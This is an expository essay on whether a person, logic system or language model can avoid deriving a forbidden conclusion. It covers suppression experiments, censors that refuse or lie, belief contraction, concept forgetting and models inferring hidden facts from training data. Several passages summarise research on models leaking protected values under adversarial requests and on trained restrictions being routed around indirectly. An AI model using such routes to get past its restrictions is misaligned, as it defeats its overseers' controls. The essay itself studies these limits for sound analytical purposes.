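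Immediately afterwards, people remembered fewer key details of the suppressed events than of baseline events, and the suppressed events had lost more of their vividness. There was no sign of a rebound, as only one of the 120 people recalled more details of suppressed events than before the training. Of the 61 who suppressed fears, six found the suppressed fears more vivid, and nearly as many (five) found their baseline fears more vivid. After three months, suppressed and baseline events no longer differed in recall or vividness, so the forgetting had not lasted, but the training apparently had not made fears return more strongly either.

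Other researchers have had trouble reproducing suppression-induced forgetting. *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* (Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues) reports three unsuccessful attempts. *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study of 150 people, tested online with an experimenter present. The effects were only 0.03 with the original cue and 0.06 with a new one, neither distinguishable from zero. *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 80 people that found a small effect, which was statistically significant by the usual test but not supported by a Bayesian analysis.

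The largest review, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It combined 500 effects from 120 studies and estimated d at between 0.2 and 0.4, with suppression reducing recall by about six percentage points. The effect was larger for personal memories and worries than for words or images, and it grew with repetition when researchers used the original cue. This may help explain why Mamat and Anderson found forgetting online when Wiechert and colleagues did not. However, Anderson also co-wrote the review, and results varied greatly among studies. The average effect is probably real, but small and dependent on the conditions.

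Even when people do forget the words they suppress, suppression may not be the cause. *Intentional Forgetting Needs Intentional Remembering*, by Singer, Darchi and colleagues, raises the possibility that other words, which people recall during the same phase, crowd out the suppressed ones. If so, the task is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it appears.

### Language models with a forbidden word

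Researchers have looked for the same effects in language models, where they can measure internal activity directly instead of relying on reports. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (*Don't Think of the White Bear*, 2025) gave nine openly available models prompts that named a topic and forbade a word, such as to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep. They then added up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text and measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next.

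In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text, which Mann and colleagues call a rebound. Related text, such as sentences about cows and pigs, generally produced the strongest rebound, and repetition the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no rebound. A weakness of the main comparison is that both sides followed a prompt containing the word. A word that has just appeared in a text often becomes more likely to appear again, whether or not anyone has forbidden it, so some of the rebound may be this ordinary effect fading with distance.

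Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of one model, Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier parts of a text influence the next word. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. The strongest heads of both kinds were mostly in the middle layers. An instruction not to mention something can therefore trigger both processes that promote the word and processes that suppress it, and the output depends on which are stronger.

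*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a model produced a word it had been told not to use. In 40% of them, the instruction had made the word less likely, but not by enough to prevent it. In just over a quarter, naming the word had made it more likely. The paper suggests describing the word instead, for example as the one that rhymes with "ferris" if the word is "Paris". This resembles the Think/No-Think task, where participants know the target only through its cue.

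But forbidding a concept by description instead of by name may not keep it out of a model's internal activity. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave a model a task such as describing an arctic environment, then asked for a white bear, forbade one, forbade a "large white mammal living in arctic regions", or added nothing. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the activity indicated a bear. Scores were highest when the prompt asked for a bear, somewhat lower when it forbade one by name, and much lower when it added nothing. Forbidding the bear by description also raised scores above those for the prompt that added nothing, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

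In Wegner's strongest cases, people think of something more when they are avoiding it than when they are trying to think of it. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find this in the models they tested. They suggest that the models may have kept a representation of the bear to check their output against it, which is roughly what the second premise predicts. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and they acknowledge that the representation might merely accompany successful avoidance. When they probed only the last position in the text, the effect of a direct ban peaked at the third layer and then faded. A model that had only read the words "white bear" might show the same pattern.

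Some evidence suggests that suppressed concepts affect what models write. When the forbidden topic was self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Across all topics, the text was slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than when the prompt had not mentioned it (d = 0.23). This suggests that a listener might be able to infer what a speaker is avoiding.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked larger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to write out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their internal activity matched a pattern associated with the word. The match was stronger when the models were told to think about aquariums. When they were told not to, it was weaker but usually still above the level for unrelated words.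 Statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" had little or none of this effect, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a negative sentence about the word.

The more capable models were no better at keeping the word out, and the gap between "think" and "don't think" was typically larger in the earlier, less capable models. But in Opus 4.1 the word's representation faded to its ordinary level by the final layer, which determines the next word, while in the Claude 3 models it persisted through that layer. Greater capability therefore went with a clearer separation between representing a word and saying it.

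Someone outside the model can also enforce a ban. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has language models play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. It compares telling the model which words to avoid, blocking those words as the model generates text, and altering the model's internal activity to suppress the concepts. With the second and third methods, the model doesn't need to watch for anything because the experimenter has the list. Avoidance may still require a representation of what to avoid, but someone other than the model can hold it.

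### Thoughts that have not yet formed

In almost all these experiments, the thought is present before the attempt to suppress it. The experimenter names the white bear. People in Think/No-Think studies first learn the words they will later suppress, and researchers drop those who don't learn enough of them. Mamat and Anderson's participants had already described their fears in writing. The language models' prompts contain the forbidden word or a description of it. These cases are all like that of someone who has already worked out that the code is 63 and is trying to stop thinking about it.

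Such a person would gain little even if suppression worked as well as it ever has. *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta* reports that people recalled 82.5% of the words they had suppressed, against 87% of baseline words. Even complete forgetting wouldn't be enough, because someone who forgets 63 but remembers the two clues can work it out again in three lines. A word pair is different, since nobody who forgets that "maple" goes with "waffle" can recover it by logic.

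A person who has never worked out the code has one advantage, which is that she has no memory of it for a cue to bring back. The closest evidence comes from the people who tried not to add pairs of numbers, since they didn't have the sum when they began. A longer derivation would give her more time to stop than they had, but she doesn't know what the forbidden conclusion is, so she can't watch for it the way Wegner's participants could watch for a bear. She has to watch for the steps that lead to it, such as substituting one clue into the other, and stop before the last one gives her the answer.

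## Recognizing where a line of reasoning leads before reaching the end

A guard that checks the steps of a derivation instead of its conclusion has to judge the derivation before it is finished. This is fairly easy in the case of the safe, but in most reasoning it is less clear where the steps lead. A mathematician may prove a lemma and learn only years later what follows from it. Stopping her too late lets her reach the forbidden conclusion, while stopping her too early keeps her from answering a permitted question.

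### Why a guard can't be exact

An ideal guard would stop every line of thought that leads to the forbidden conclusion and no others. No algorithm can do this in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the logic of "not" and "if" and can express most mathematical theories. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can tell, for all premises and conclusions, whether the premises entail the conclusion. A modern version of Turing's proof uses premises that describe a computer program and the conclusion that the program eventually stops. The premises entail this conclusion exactly when the program stops, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

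Biskup and Weibert note in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* that entailment in first-order logic is "semi-decidable". A computer can generate every possible proof in turn, so if a conclusion follows, it will eventually find a proof. But if the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may go on forever without showing that the line of reasoning was harmless.

It doesn't help that the guard has only one conclusion to protect. Let T be a set of premises that includes the basic rules of arithmetic, and let S be a forbidden conclusion that T does not entail by itself. The guard has to decide whether S would follow if the reasoner added a new result, A. But

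T and A together entail S exactly when T and not-S together entail not-A.

No algorithm can determine in every case what follows from consistent premises that include basic arithmetic, so a guard that always reaches a verdict will be wrong about some A. If it allows any line of thought for which it can't find a proof of S within an hour, it will miss some long routes to S. If it blocks everything it can't show to be harmless, it will block some harmless questions.

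In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015) studied databases that come with general rules for deriving further facts. They proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such a database has an optimal guard of the type that works from an edited version of the data. They did find algorithms for several less expressive languages for writing the rules.

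These theorems don't apply to the safe, because there are only a hundred codes and a guard could check them all. They also don't quite fit someone who already has both clues. Her premises entail the code, so she could extend any line of thought until she reached it, and the guard needs to know how close she is. An algorithm can always determine whether a proof of at most n steps exists by trying every proof up to that length. But the number of proofs grows very quickly with n, and a more able reasoner takes more steps at a time, so her guard has to look further ahead.

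Looking ahead can also defeat the guard's purpose. A guard that doesn't know the code has to search for any proof that ends in "the code is …". If the search succeeds, the guard has carried out the derivation it was meant to prevent. A guard in the same mind would do better to rely on signs that the conclusion is near, such as both clues appearing in one calculation, though it will sometimes misread them.

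### What stopping can reveal

Suppose the person with the clues lists the ten codes whose digits sum to nine, from 90 down, and checks each against the doubling clue. The guard lets her reject 90, 81 and 72, then stops her. If she knows that it stops her only when the next step would give her the answer, she can conclude that the code is 63.

A single question can have the same effect. Suppose she knows only that the digits sum to nine and that the first is larger, which leaves 54, 63, 72, 81 and 90. A guard that knows the rest decides which of her questions to answer, and she asks whether the code is divisible by seven. "No" would leave four codes, but "yes" would leave only 63. If the guard refuses only when the true answer would reveal the code, it refuses this question only when the code is 63, so anyone who knows this rule can treat the refusal as a "yes".

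The guard can avoid this by refusing whenever either answer would single out a code, even if that answer is false. Its refusal then leaves all five candidates in place. But she then gets no answer even if the code is 72, when a "no" would have been harmless. A guard that must not know the code can also use this rule, because applying it requires only the question and the list of candidates.

People face the same problem in conversation. O'Callahan (2018), in *On Keeping Secrets*, recalls a conference dinner at which someone asked whether Google was working on a browser. He knew about Chrome and had promised to keep it secret. He would not lie, and he thought that refusing to answer or obviously changing the subject would amount to saying yes. If he had been known for refusing all questions about other companies' plans, a refusal would have revealed nothing.

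A refusal can also leak a secret more crudely, by quoting it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models had access to a protected value while handling adversarial requests. The final answer contained the value in 52 of 895 trials, and the paper classifies 27 of those answers as refusals that quoted it. Because the models already had the value, the experiment tested whether they could withhold it, not whether they could avoid deriving it.

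A guard must also remember the answers it has already allowed. With the same five candidates, saying whether the first digit is even is safe, because that leaves either 63 and 81 or the other three codes. Saying whether the code is above seventy is also safe on its own, because that leaves either 54 and 63 or the other three. But if the code is 63, the two answers together identify it, so a guard that has allowed one of these questions has to refuse the other. It can allow only one informative yes-or-no question about these five codes, because any further division of the remaining two or three would put one code by itself.

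### Refusing and lying

Computer scientists have studied this problem in databases since at least 1983, when Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet published a paper on answering queries without revealing secrets. The field is now called controlled query evaluation. A program known as a censor checks each question against what the user has already learned, and withholds or changes the answer if the truth would let the user infer a secret.

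Biskup and Weibert give the example of a database of job applicants that must not reveal who has cancer, though it may reveal who doesn't. A censor that refused to answer only about applicants with cancer would identify them all, so it must also refuse to answer about healthy ones. By their standard, a censor is secure if, for every secret, some possible database in which that secret is false would have produced the same answers. They assume that the user knows both the list of possible secrets and the censor's algorithm. This assumption is reasonable for a reasoner guarding against its own conclusions, because it may be able to examine its own censor.

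Answering "I don't know" can be just as revealing, because a user may be able to work out that a record would be missing only if the secret were true. Biskup and Weibert's censor therefore refuses to answer in three types of case where the true answer would be harmless by itself, and they prove that a censor relying only on refusals can't be secure with fewer.

Other censors give false answers. In *Foundations of Secure Deductive Databases*, Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995) designed one that does so only when necessary. They proved that answering securely in a dialogue of yes-or-no questions is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The same is true of ordinary databases of this kind, so secrecy did not make the problem fundamentally harder.

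A user may not notice a lie, whereas a refusal is obvious. But a guard that can lie but not refuse may face a question that it can't answer safely either way. Suppose it must keep the owner of the clues from settling on any of the five codes, even a wrong one. She asks whether the code is 54, then 63, then 72, and each time the answer is "no". That leaves 81 and 90. If she now asks whether it is 81, "yes" gives her one code and "no" gives her the other. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, call a case in which every answer is harmful a "hopeless situation". They give two solutions. The guard can refuse in such cases, whatever the true answer is, or it can follow a stricter rule about what counts as harmful, so that such cases never arise. The stricter rule doesn't help in this example, because she knew from the start that one of the five codes must be right.

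Biskup and Bonatti (2004) combined lying with refusal for complete databases. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work and proposes a censor that gives honest answers for as long as possible, a property called the "longest honeymoon". Because future questions are unknown, the censor gives priority to earlier ones. It also treats all users as one person, in case they share their answers. The method is efficient for yes-or-no questions but can be intractable for questions that ask for a list of answers.

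When someone tries to avoid her own conclusion by lying to herself, the lie can also make her other beliefs less accurate. If the code is 63 and her guard leads her to believe that it isn't divisible by seven, she will rule out 63. Her credence that the code is above seventy will rise from 0.6 to 0.75, even though the code is below seventy. A refusal leaves her without an answer, but it doesn't make her answers to other questions worse.

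Database research is of limited help to her because it protects secrets from users who lack the information to infer them. Biskup and Weibert's security proof requires that the user's initial knowledge not entail any secret. Someone who has both clues fails this condition before she asks anything. The proof could cover her only if she kept the clues in separate fragments and the guard controlled what passed between them.

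### Routes through distant fields

If a guard can't judge each line of thought exactly, it could keep the reasoner away from a whole subject. This protects the conclusion only if every route to it passes through that subject. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* points out that withholding only the sensitive data in a database may not be enough, because a user may be able to infer it from other data that depend on it. For example, if a company hides an employee's salary but shows her grade and the salary for each grade, a user can work out what she earns.

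In mathematics the connection can be much harder to see. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested that if there were a solution for some prime p above three, the equation

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

would describe a very strange elliptic curve. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that this curve could not be "modular", which means, roughly, that it could not correspond to a highly symmetrical type of function called a modular form. But according to a conjecture that began with work in the 1950s, every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. By 1994 Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, had proved enough of the conjecture to cover Frey's curve, so the curve can't exist and neither can the solution.

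A guard set up in 1970 to prevent a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have had little reason to stop work on the modularity conjecture. In 1986, Ribet showed that proving the conjecture would be enough to prove the theorem. A more able guard might have suspected the connection sooner, but to be sure of it, the guard would have had to prove Ribet's result, which is itself a large part of the theorem's proof.

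Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that training a mind to avoid certain thoughts may not stop it from reaching their results, because general patterns of thought, each useful and harmless, can combine into a route the training didn't cover. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem fits this argument only in part. The modularity conjecture was useful in its own right, and nobody designed it to get around a restriction. But Wiles took it up because he wanted to prove Fermat's theorem, and a guard could have noticed that aim even without recognizing the method. Without Frey's idea, someone could have proved the conjecture and never thought of Fermat. An indirect route is therefore most dangerous when a reasoner is looking for one or makes such connections without trying, as a near-omniscient reasoner might well do.

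### What a wide margin costs

An inexact guard might be enough if it stops the reasoner well before the conclusion. We can use the safe to measure how much reasoning this would block. Suppose she has only the sum clue, which leaves ten possible codes. A yes-or-no question can split them into two groups in 511 ways. The guard refuses any question that could leave fewer than a set number of codes.

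| Minimum number of codes left | Divisions allowed | Share of the 511 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 501 | 98% |
| 3 | 456 | 89% |
| 4 | 336 | 66% |
| 5 | 126 | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% |

A small margin rules out few questions at first. With a minimum of three codes, the guard still allows almost nine-tenths of the possible questions, and if the codes are equally likely, her credence in any one of them can't rise above a third. Similarly, Bonatti and colleagues describe a method by Biskup and others that refuses queries to keep the probability of every secret below a chosen threshold. But raising her guard's minimum to five rules out three-quarters of the questions, and raising it to six rules out all of them. The table covers only her first question, and each answer leaves fewer codes for the next.

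The wider margin protects her against small pieces of information that the guard didn't foresee. If five codes remain and she overhears that the code is not 90, four would still remain. But no margin of this kind protects her against the doubling clue, which picks out 63 from any of these lists that includes 63. A margin measured in steps has the same weakness, because one new theorem can make a very long derivation short, as Ribet's did. It also has to grow with the reasoner's ability, since a derivation that takes one person a month may take another a few seconds.

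The most cautious guard would allow only questions with the same answer for every candidate, such as whether the code is divisible by nine. She could then learn nothing about which code it is. Database researchers call a similar standard "perfect privacy", and Cuenca Grau and colleagues note that it may prevent a database with general rules from publishing anything meaningful.

How much a reasoner loses by keeping a wide margin therefore depends on what else it needs to think about. Someone who avoids every question about one safe loses very little, because she can still do algebra and open other safes. A mathematician who wanted to keep a wide margin around Fermat's Last Theorem would have to give up elliptic curves and modular forms, and with them much of modern number theory.

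## Giving up premises or concepts so that the conclusion no longer follows

A guard works by interrupting a derivation, so it cannot work on a logically omniscient reasoner, which believes every consequence of its beliefs without going through any steps. If such a reasoner accepts both clues, it believes that the code is 63. To stop believing this, it must give up one of the clues or lose the concepts it needs to state the conclusion. Weaker reasoners can do the same, and then they no longer have to monitor their reasoning, at least until they learn something new.

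### Giving up a belief

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM model, named after their initials, which is still the main theory of how to give up a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model describes a person by a set of sentences that includes everything that logically follows from it. The philosopher Isaac Levi took this set to contain everything the person is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes.

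To contract a set of beliefs by a sentence is to remove that sentence and enough others that it no longer follows. Removing only "the code is 63" would be useless, because the clues still imply it. In terms of possible worlds, the person has to readmit at least one world in which the sentence is false. Someone who knows the code is 63 has ruled out every other code. If she readmits just 36, she loses very little, since she still knows that the digits add up to nine and differ by three. But if she then learns that the code is odd, she can work out again that it is 63. If she readmits all the other 99 codes, she needs much more information to work it out again, but she no longer knows anything about the code. The AGM model allows either of these contractions and anything in between. For example, she could readmit 54, 72, 81 and 90, and still know that the digits add up to nine and that the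 code is above fifty.

Her memory of the change can also reveal the belief she gave up. In the AGM model, contracting by a sentence one doesn't believe has no effect, so if she remembers that removing "the code is 63" changed her beliefs, she can work out that she used to believe it.

Contraction can't remove a truth of logic, because such a truth follows from no premises. Removing a mathematical theorem is possible but impractical. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, so an omniscient mathematician who wanted to stop believing it would have to give up at least one of those axioms, and many other theorems with it. Giving up premises is more practical for facts about the world, such as the code of a safe.

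### Conclusions with more than one source

The AGM model treats all of a person's beliefs alike, including trivial ones that she holds only because they follow from others. Another approach starts from a belief base, which lists only the beliefs she holds independently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their bases have the same consequences. But if both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. So which neighboring beliefs survive can depend on which beliefs a person holds independently, as well as on everything she believes.

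Hansson's *Kernel contraction* develops a method that works well with belief bases. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted conclusion, so the set no longer implies it if any belief is removed. The method finds every kernel and removes at least one belief from each.

Let p be "the code is 63", a be "the owner was born in 1963" and b be "nobody has changed the factory setting". Suppose someone has never heard the two clues but believes a, b, "if a then p" and "if b then p". One kernel contains a and "if a then p", and the other contains b and "if b then p". If she gave up only a, she could still derive p from b. She has to give up at least one belief from each kernel, and there are four ways to give up exactly one from each.

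| Beliefs removed | Beliefs kept |
|---|---|
| a; b | if a then p; if b then p |
| a; if b then p | if a then p; b |
| if a then p; b | a; if b then p |
| if a then p; if b then p | a; b |

Logic doesn't determine which of these to choose. Gärdenfors proposed that people should keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power, which usually means giving up single facts before general laws. Someone who wants to still answer related questions well might choose differently. If people are likely to ask her about the owner's age or the history of the safe, she should keep a and b and give up the two conditionals.

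The more independent routes there are to a conclusion, the more beliefs a reasoner has to give up to avoid it. If there were ten kernels (minimal sets of beliefs that imply the conclusion), each containing two beliefs and none overlapping, she would have to remove at least ten beliefs, and there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal ways to do it. If all ten kernels shared a premise, she could remove that premise and keep everything else. A conclusion is therefore harder to give up when many lines of evidence support it than when it rests on a single source. To stop believing that the Earth is round, for example, a person would have to give up at least one belief from astronomy and one from navigation, and would still have to explain away photographs.

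She also has to find every kernel, because the conclusion still follows if she misses even one. An omniscient reasoner would know them all. Any other reasoner faces the guard's problem again, because in first-order logic no algorithm can always determine whether the remaining beliefs still imply the conclusion.

### Forgetting a concept

Contraction removes a belief but leaves the person able to think about the subject. Logicians also study a more drastic operation called forgetting, which removes a concept from the language in which the person thinks. George Boole described a version of it in 1854, and Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter brought it into artificial intelligence research in 1994. To forget p, take the whole body of belief T, write one version in which p is true and another in which it is false, and join them with "or":

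forget(T, p) = (T with p true) or (T with p false).

Suppose T consists of "if a then p" and "if p then c". When p is true, the first sentence is automatically true and the second reduces to c. When p is false, the second is automatically true and the first reduces to "not a". Joining the two cases with "or" gives "not a, or c", which is equivalent to "if a then c", so a still implies c after p is removed.

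This is true in general for propositional logic. Suppose s follows from T and does not mention p. Then s follows both from T with p set to true and from T with p set to false, so it follows from the two joined by "or". Forgetting p also adds nothing, because p must be true or false, so T already implies the result. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, list this among the basic properties of forgetting, along with the fact that a person can forget several concepts in any order. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, call the result a uniform interpolant, which is the strongest statement in the smaller vocabulary that follows from the person's old beliefs.

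In the example with the owner's birth year, forgetting p leaves a and b, as in the last row of the table. Forgetting a concept is different from crossing out every sentence that mentions it. Both original clues mention the first digit, so crossing them out would leave nothing. But an omniscient reasoner that forgets the first digit still believes that the second digit is 3, because this follows from the clues and does not mention the first digit.

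A conclusion can therefore survive even if every argument for it used the forgotten concept. Eiter and Kern-Isberner consider a host who believes that white wine is needed if fish is served, and also if it isn't. The host can conclude that white wine is needed, and still believes this after forgetting the concept of fish. To give up that conclusion, the host would have to contract by it or forget the concept of white wine.

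Forgetting a concept can also take a lot of work, and the result may be much longer than the original, even after simplification. If each step were quick and always kept the result short, a person could quickly test whether any set of beliefs is consistent by forgetting every concept in turn and checking whether "true" or "false" was left. But no known method of testing consistency is fast in every case.

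### Richer logics

Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, defines forgetting a concept without Boole's formula, as keeping exactly those consequences that don't mention the concept, in any logic. But in some logics, no finite list of sentences that avoid the concept can express all of these consequences. Suppose a reasoner believes that there is someone in a queue, that everyone in the queue has someone in it behind them, that nobody is behind themselves, and that anyone behind a person behind you is also behind you. These beliefs imply that the queue is infinite. If the reasoner forgets the concept "behind", it can still conclude that the queue contains at least two people, at least three, and so on. First-order logic can express each of these conclusions without the word "behind", but no finite number of them implies all the rest.

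A finite result always exists in propositional logic and in some logics of knowledge, including S5, but not always in first-order logic or in S4, a close relative of S5. *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) extends this guarantee to several logics that also describe what a group would know if its members pooled their information.

Lin and Reiter's way of forgetting a relation can leave more behind than Delgrande's. van Benthem (2026) gives an example in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*. The example starts with the first-order truths about the order of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds a new concept, "blue", with the claims that some number is blue and that there is no smallest blue number. Lin and Reiter's method replaces "blue" with "there is some collection of numbers such that …", which leaves the claim that some collection has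 members but no smallest one. That claim is false of the ordinary whole numbers. No first-order sentence about order alone can express it, so Delgrande's definition leaves only the truths about order. Someone trying to lose a concept might prefer Delgrande's version, because under Lin and Reiter's she would still believe that something fits the description of what she has forgotten.

### Concepts that the rest of the vocabulary fixes

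After dismissing Martin Lampe, his servant of many years, Immanuel Kant wrote in a notebook that the name Lampe "must be forgotten completely now". Eiter and Kern-Isberner tell this story to introduce Delgrande's method for forgetting an individual, which replaces the name with "someone". Kant would then believe that he had dismissed someone who had served him for many years. If he had dismissed only one such person, he could still pick out Lampe without the name.

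Suppose someone wants to forget a concept and keep the rest of her vocabulary. The kept vocabulary fixes the concept implicitly if any two situations that fit her beliefs, and agree on everything she can describe in that vocabulary, also agree on where the concept applies. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, whenever this condition holds, her beliefs imply an explicit definition of the concept, which is a formula in the kept vocabulary that, according to those beliefs, applies to exactly the same things as the concept.

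The definition need not be one that she has ever written down. Suppose she believes three things about a shop, in an example with the same structure as one from Koopmann and colleagues:

- If the shop is open, it is a weekday and the manager is in.
- If it is a weekday and the till is on, the shop is open.
- If the manager is in, the till is on.

Together these imply that the shop is open exactly when it is a weekday and the manager is in. If the reasoner forgets the concepts "open" and "till" but knows that it is Tuesday and that the manager is in, she still has all the information that "the shop is open" used to give her. If someone asks her whether the shop is open, she can't answer until they explain what they mean by "open", because she no longer understands the word.

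The usual proof gets the definition from a copy of her beliefs in which new words, "open*" and "till*", replace "open" and "till" and everything else stays the same. Because the kept vocabulary fixes whether the shop is open, the original and the copy together imply that it is open exactly if it is open*. So her beliefs, together with "the shop is open", imply that if the copy is true, the shop is open*. By Craig's interpolation theorem, which ten Cate and Comer (2025) describe in detail in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, whenever one statement implies another, some third statement follows from the first, implies the second and uses only vocabulary that they share. Here, the first two statements share only the vocabulary she kept, and the third is the definition, "it is a weekday and the manager is in".

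Some logics lack this property, so in them the kept vocabulary can fix a concept without containing any formula that defines it. Craig's theorem also fails if one considers only finite structures, as ten Cate and Comer note. The lack of a definition doesn't help someone who wants to lose a concept, because the facts she keeps still leave only one possible answer about where it applies.

Van Benthem points out that a definition may be too unwieldy for people to grasp or use. If an ordinary person's only remaining definition of a concept were a million symbols long, they would have lost the concept for practical purposes. Length is less of an obstacle to a more able reasoner, and a near-omniscient one could apply the long definition as easily as the word, so it would still have the concept.

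### When a subject is separable

A subject can be removed cleanly only if the reasoner keeps its other knowledge and that knowledge does not determine the answers to questions about the subject. Removing a defined concept meets the first condition but not the second. A person who forgets the word "mother" keeps everything else she knew about women and their children, so she can still tell which women are mothers.

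A subject that meets both conditions has no links to the rest of what the reasoner believes. Koopmann and colleagues define a splitting of a set of beliefs as a way of rewriting it in parts that share no vocabulary except logical words such as "and" and "not". They show that every finite set of beliefs in propositional logic has a unique finest splitting. Whether two subjects can be separated therefore depends on what the beliefs imply, not on how the person worded them.

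If a reasoner's beliefs are consistent and split into one part about safes and another about gardening, every conclusion about gardening alone follows from the gardening part. The reasoner can therefore drop everything about safes without losing any of those conclusions, and it then can't work out a safe's code by thinking about gardening. Learning more about gardening alone doesn't change this, but learning something that connects the two subjects does, such as that the owner's code is the number of roses in her garden.

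The two digits of a single code are a harder case. If a reasoner has only the clue that they sum to 9, the digits are not separable, because no statement about the first digit combined with a statement about the second is equivalent to the clue. With both clues, an omniscient reasoner's beliefs do split, into "the first digit is 6" and "the second digit is 3". It could drop the first belief and keep the second, but it would also have to drop the sum clue, since otherwise it could subtract 3 from 9 and recover the first digit. So even when beliefs split cleanly, a reasoner that gives up one part may also have to give up some of the beliefs it started with, because they connect the two parts.

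These results concern what follows with certainty. A subject that can't be defined from its neighbors may still be easy to guess. If most owners use their year of birth as a code, knowing that this owner was born in '63 wouldn't determine the code but would make 63 very likely. Van Benthem asks whether Beth's and Craig's theorems have versions that allow for exceptions or probabilities. Such versions would be closer to what someone avoiding a conclusion needs.

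A reasoner can avoid working out the code of one safe while giving up almost no other knowledge, because only a few facts reveal it. Fermat's Last Theorem is at the other extreme, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a reasoner that forgot those could do very little mathematics.

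## What language models infer from data that omits the conclusion

The developers of a language model choose its training text, so they can leave out every passage that states a forbidden conclusion. But the remaining passages may still imply it, and researchers have begun to test whether models infer it from them.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave one distance or compass direction, usually to a known city at least 2,000 km away. City 50337 was Paris, but no single statement identified it as Paris or gave enough information to work that out. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney, for example, puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points,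 and a third determines which is correct.

The researchers disguised five cities in this way. When asked for the real names, with none of the statements in the prompt, the models were right 56% of the time on average. The models also had to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighboring countries. They gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess. Since a model might say "Paris" whatever the question, the researchers also measured how often it gave each name when asked about the other codes. The models did better than this baseline. The researchers call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt.

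Four other tasks gave mixed results. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions could define most of the simple ones. Models trained only on whether various sums of hidden variables were odd or even gave the variables' correct values an average probability of 80%. When each example came from one of two functions and the data had no name for either, models usually failed to identify the pair, though they beat the baseline. Models trained on single flips of a biased coin all favored 0.8 over 0.7 as the chance of it landing on its more likely side, even when the true figure was 0.7. But they favored 0.8 more strongly when it was correct, and reliably distinguishing the two takes at least 122 flips, so the models had combined many examples.

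Prior expectations could also outweigh the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5's answer was Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

The models probably reached these conclusions during training rather than when asked. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and had GPT-3.5 answer immediately, it did no better than the baseline on the cities. Training adjusted the model only to predict distances and directions, but a model that has already learned where Paris is can predict them better once it treats City 50337 as Paris. So training on a permitted task can lead a model to a conclusion that nobody requested. The models did have one hint, a standing instruction that the codes stood for real cities.

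*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews related findings. In one, a model fine-tuned on insecure code could report that the code it wrote was insecure, though nobody had told it so.

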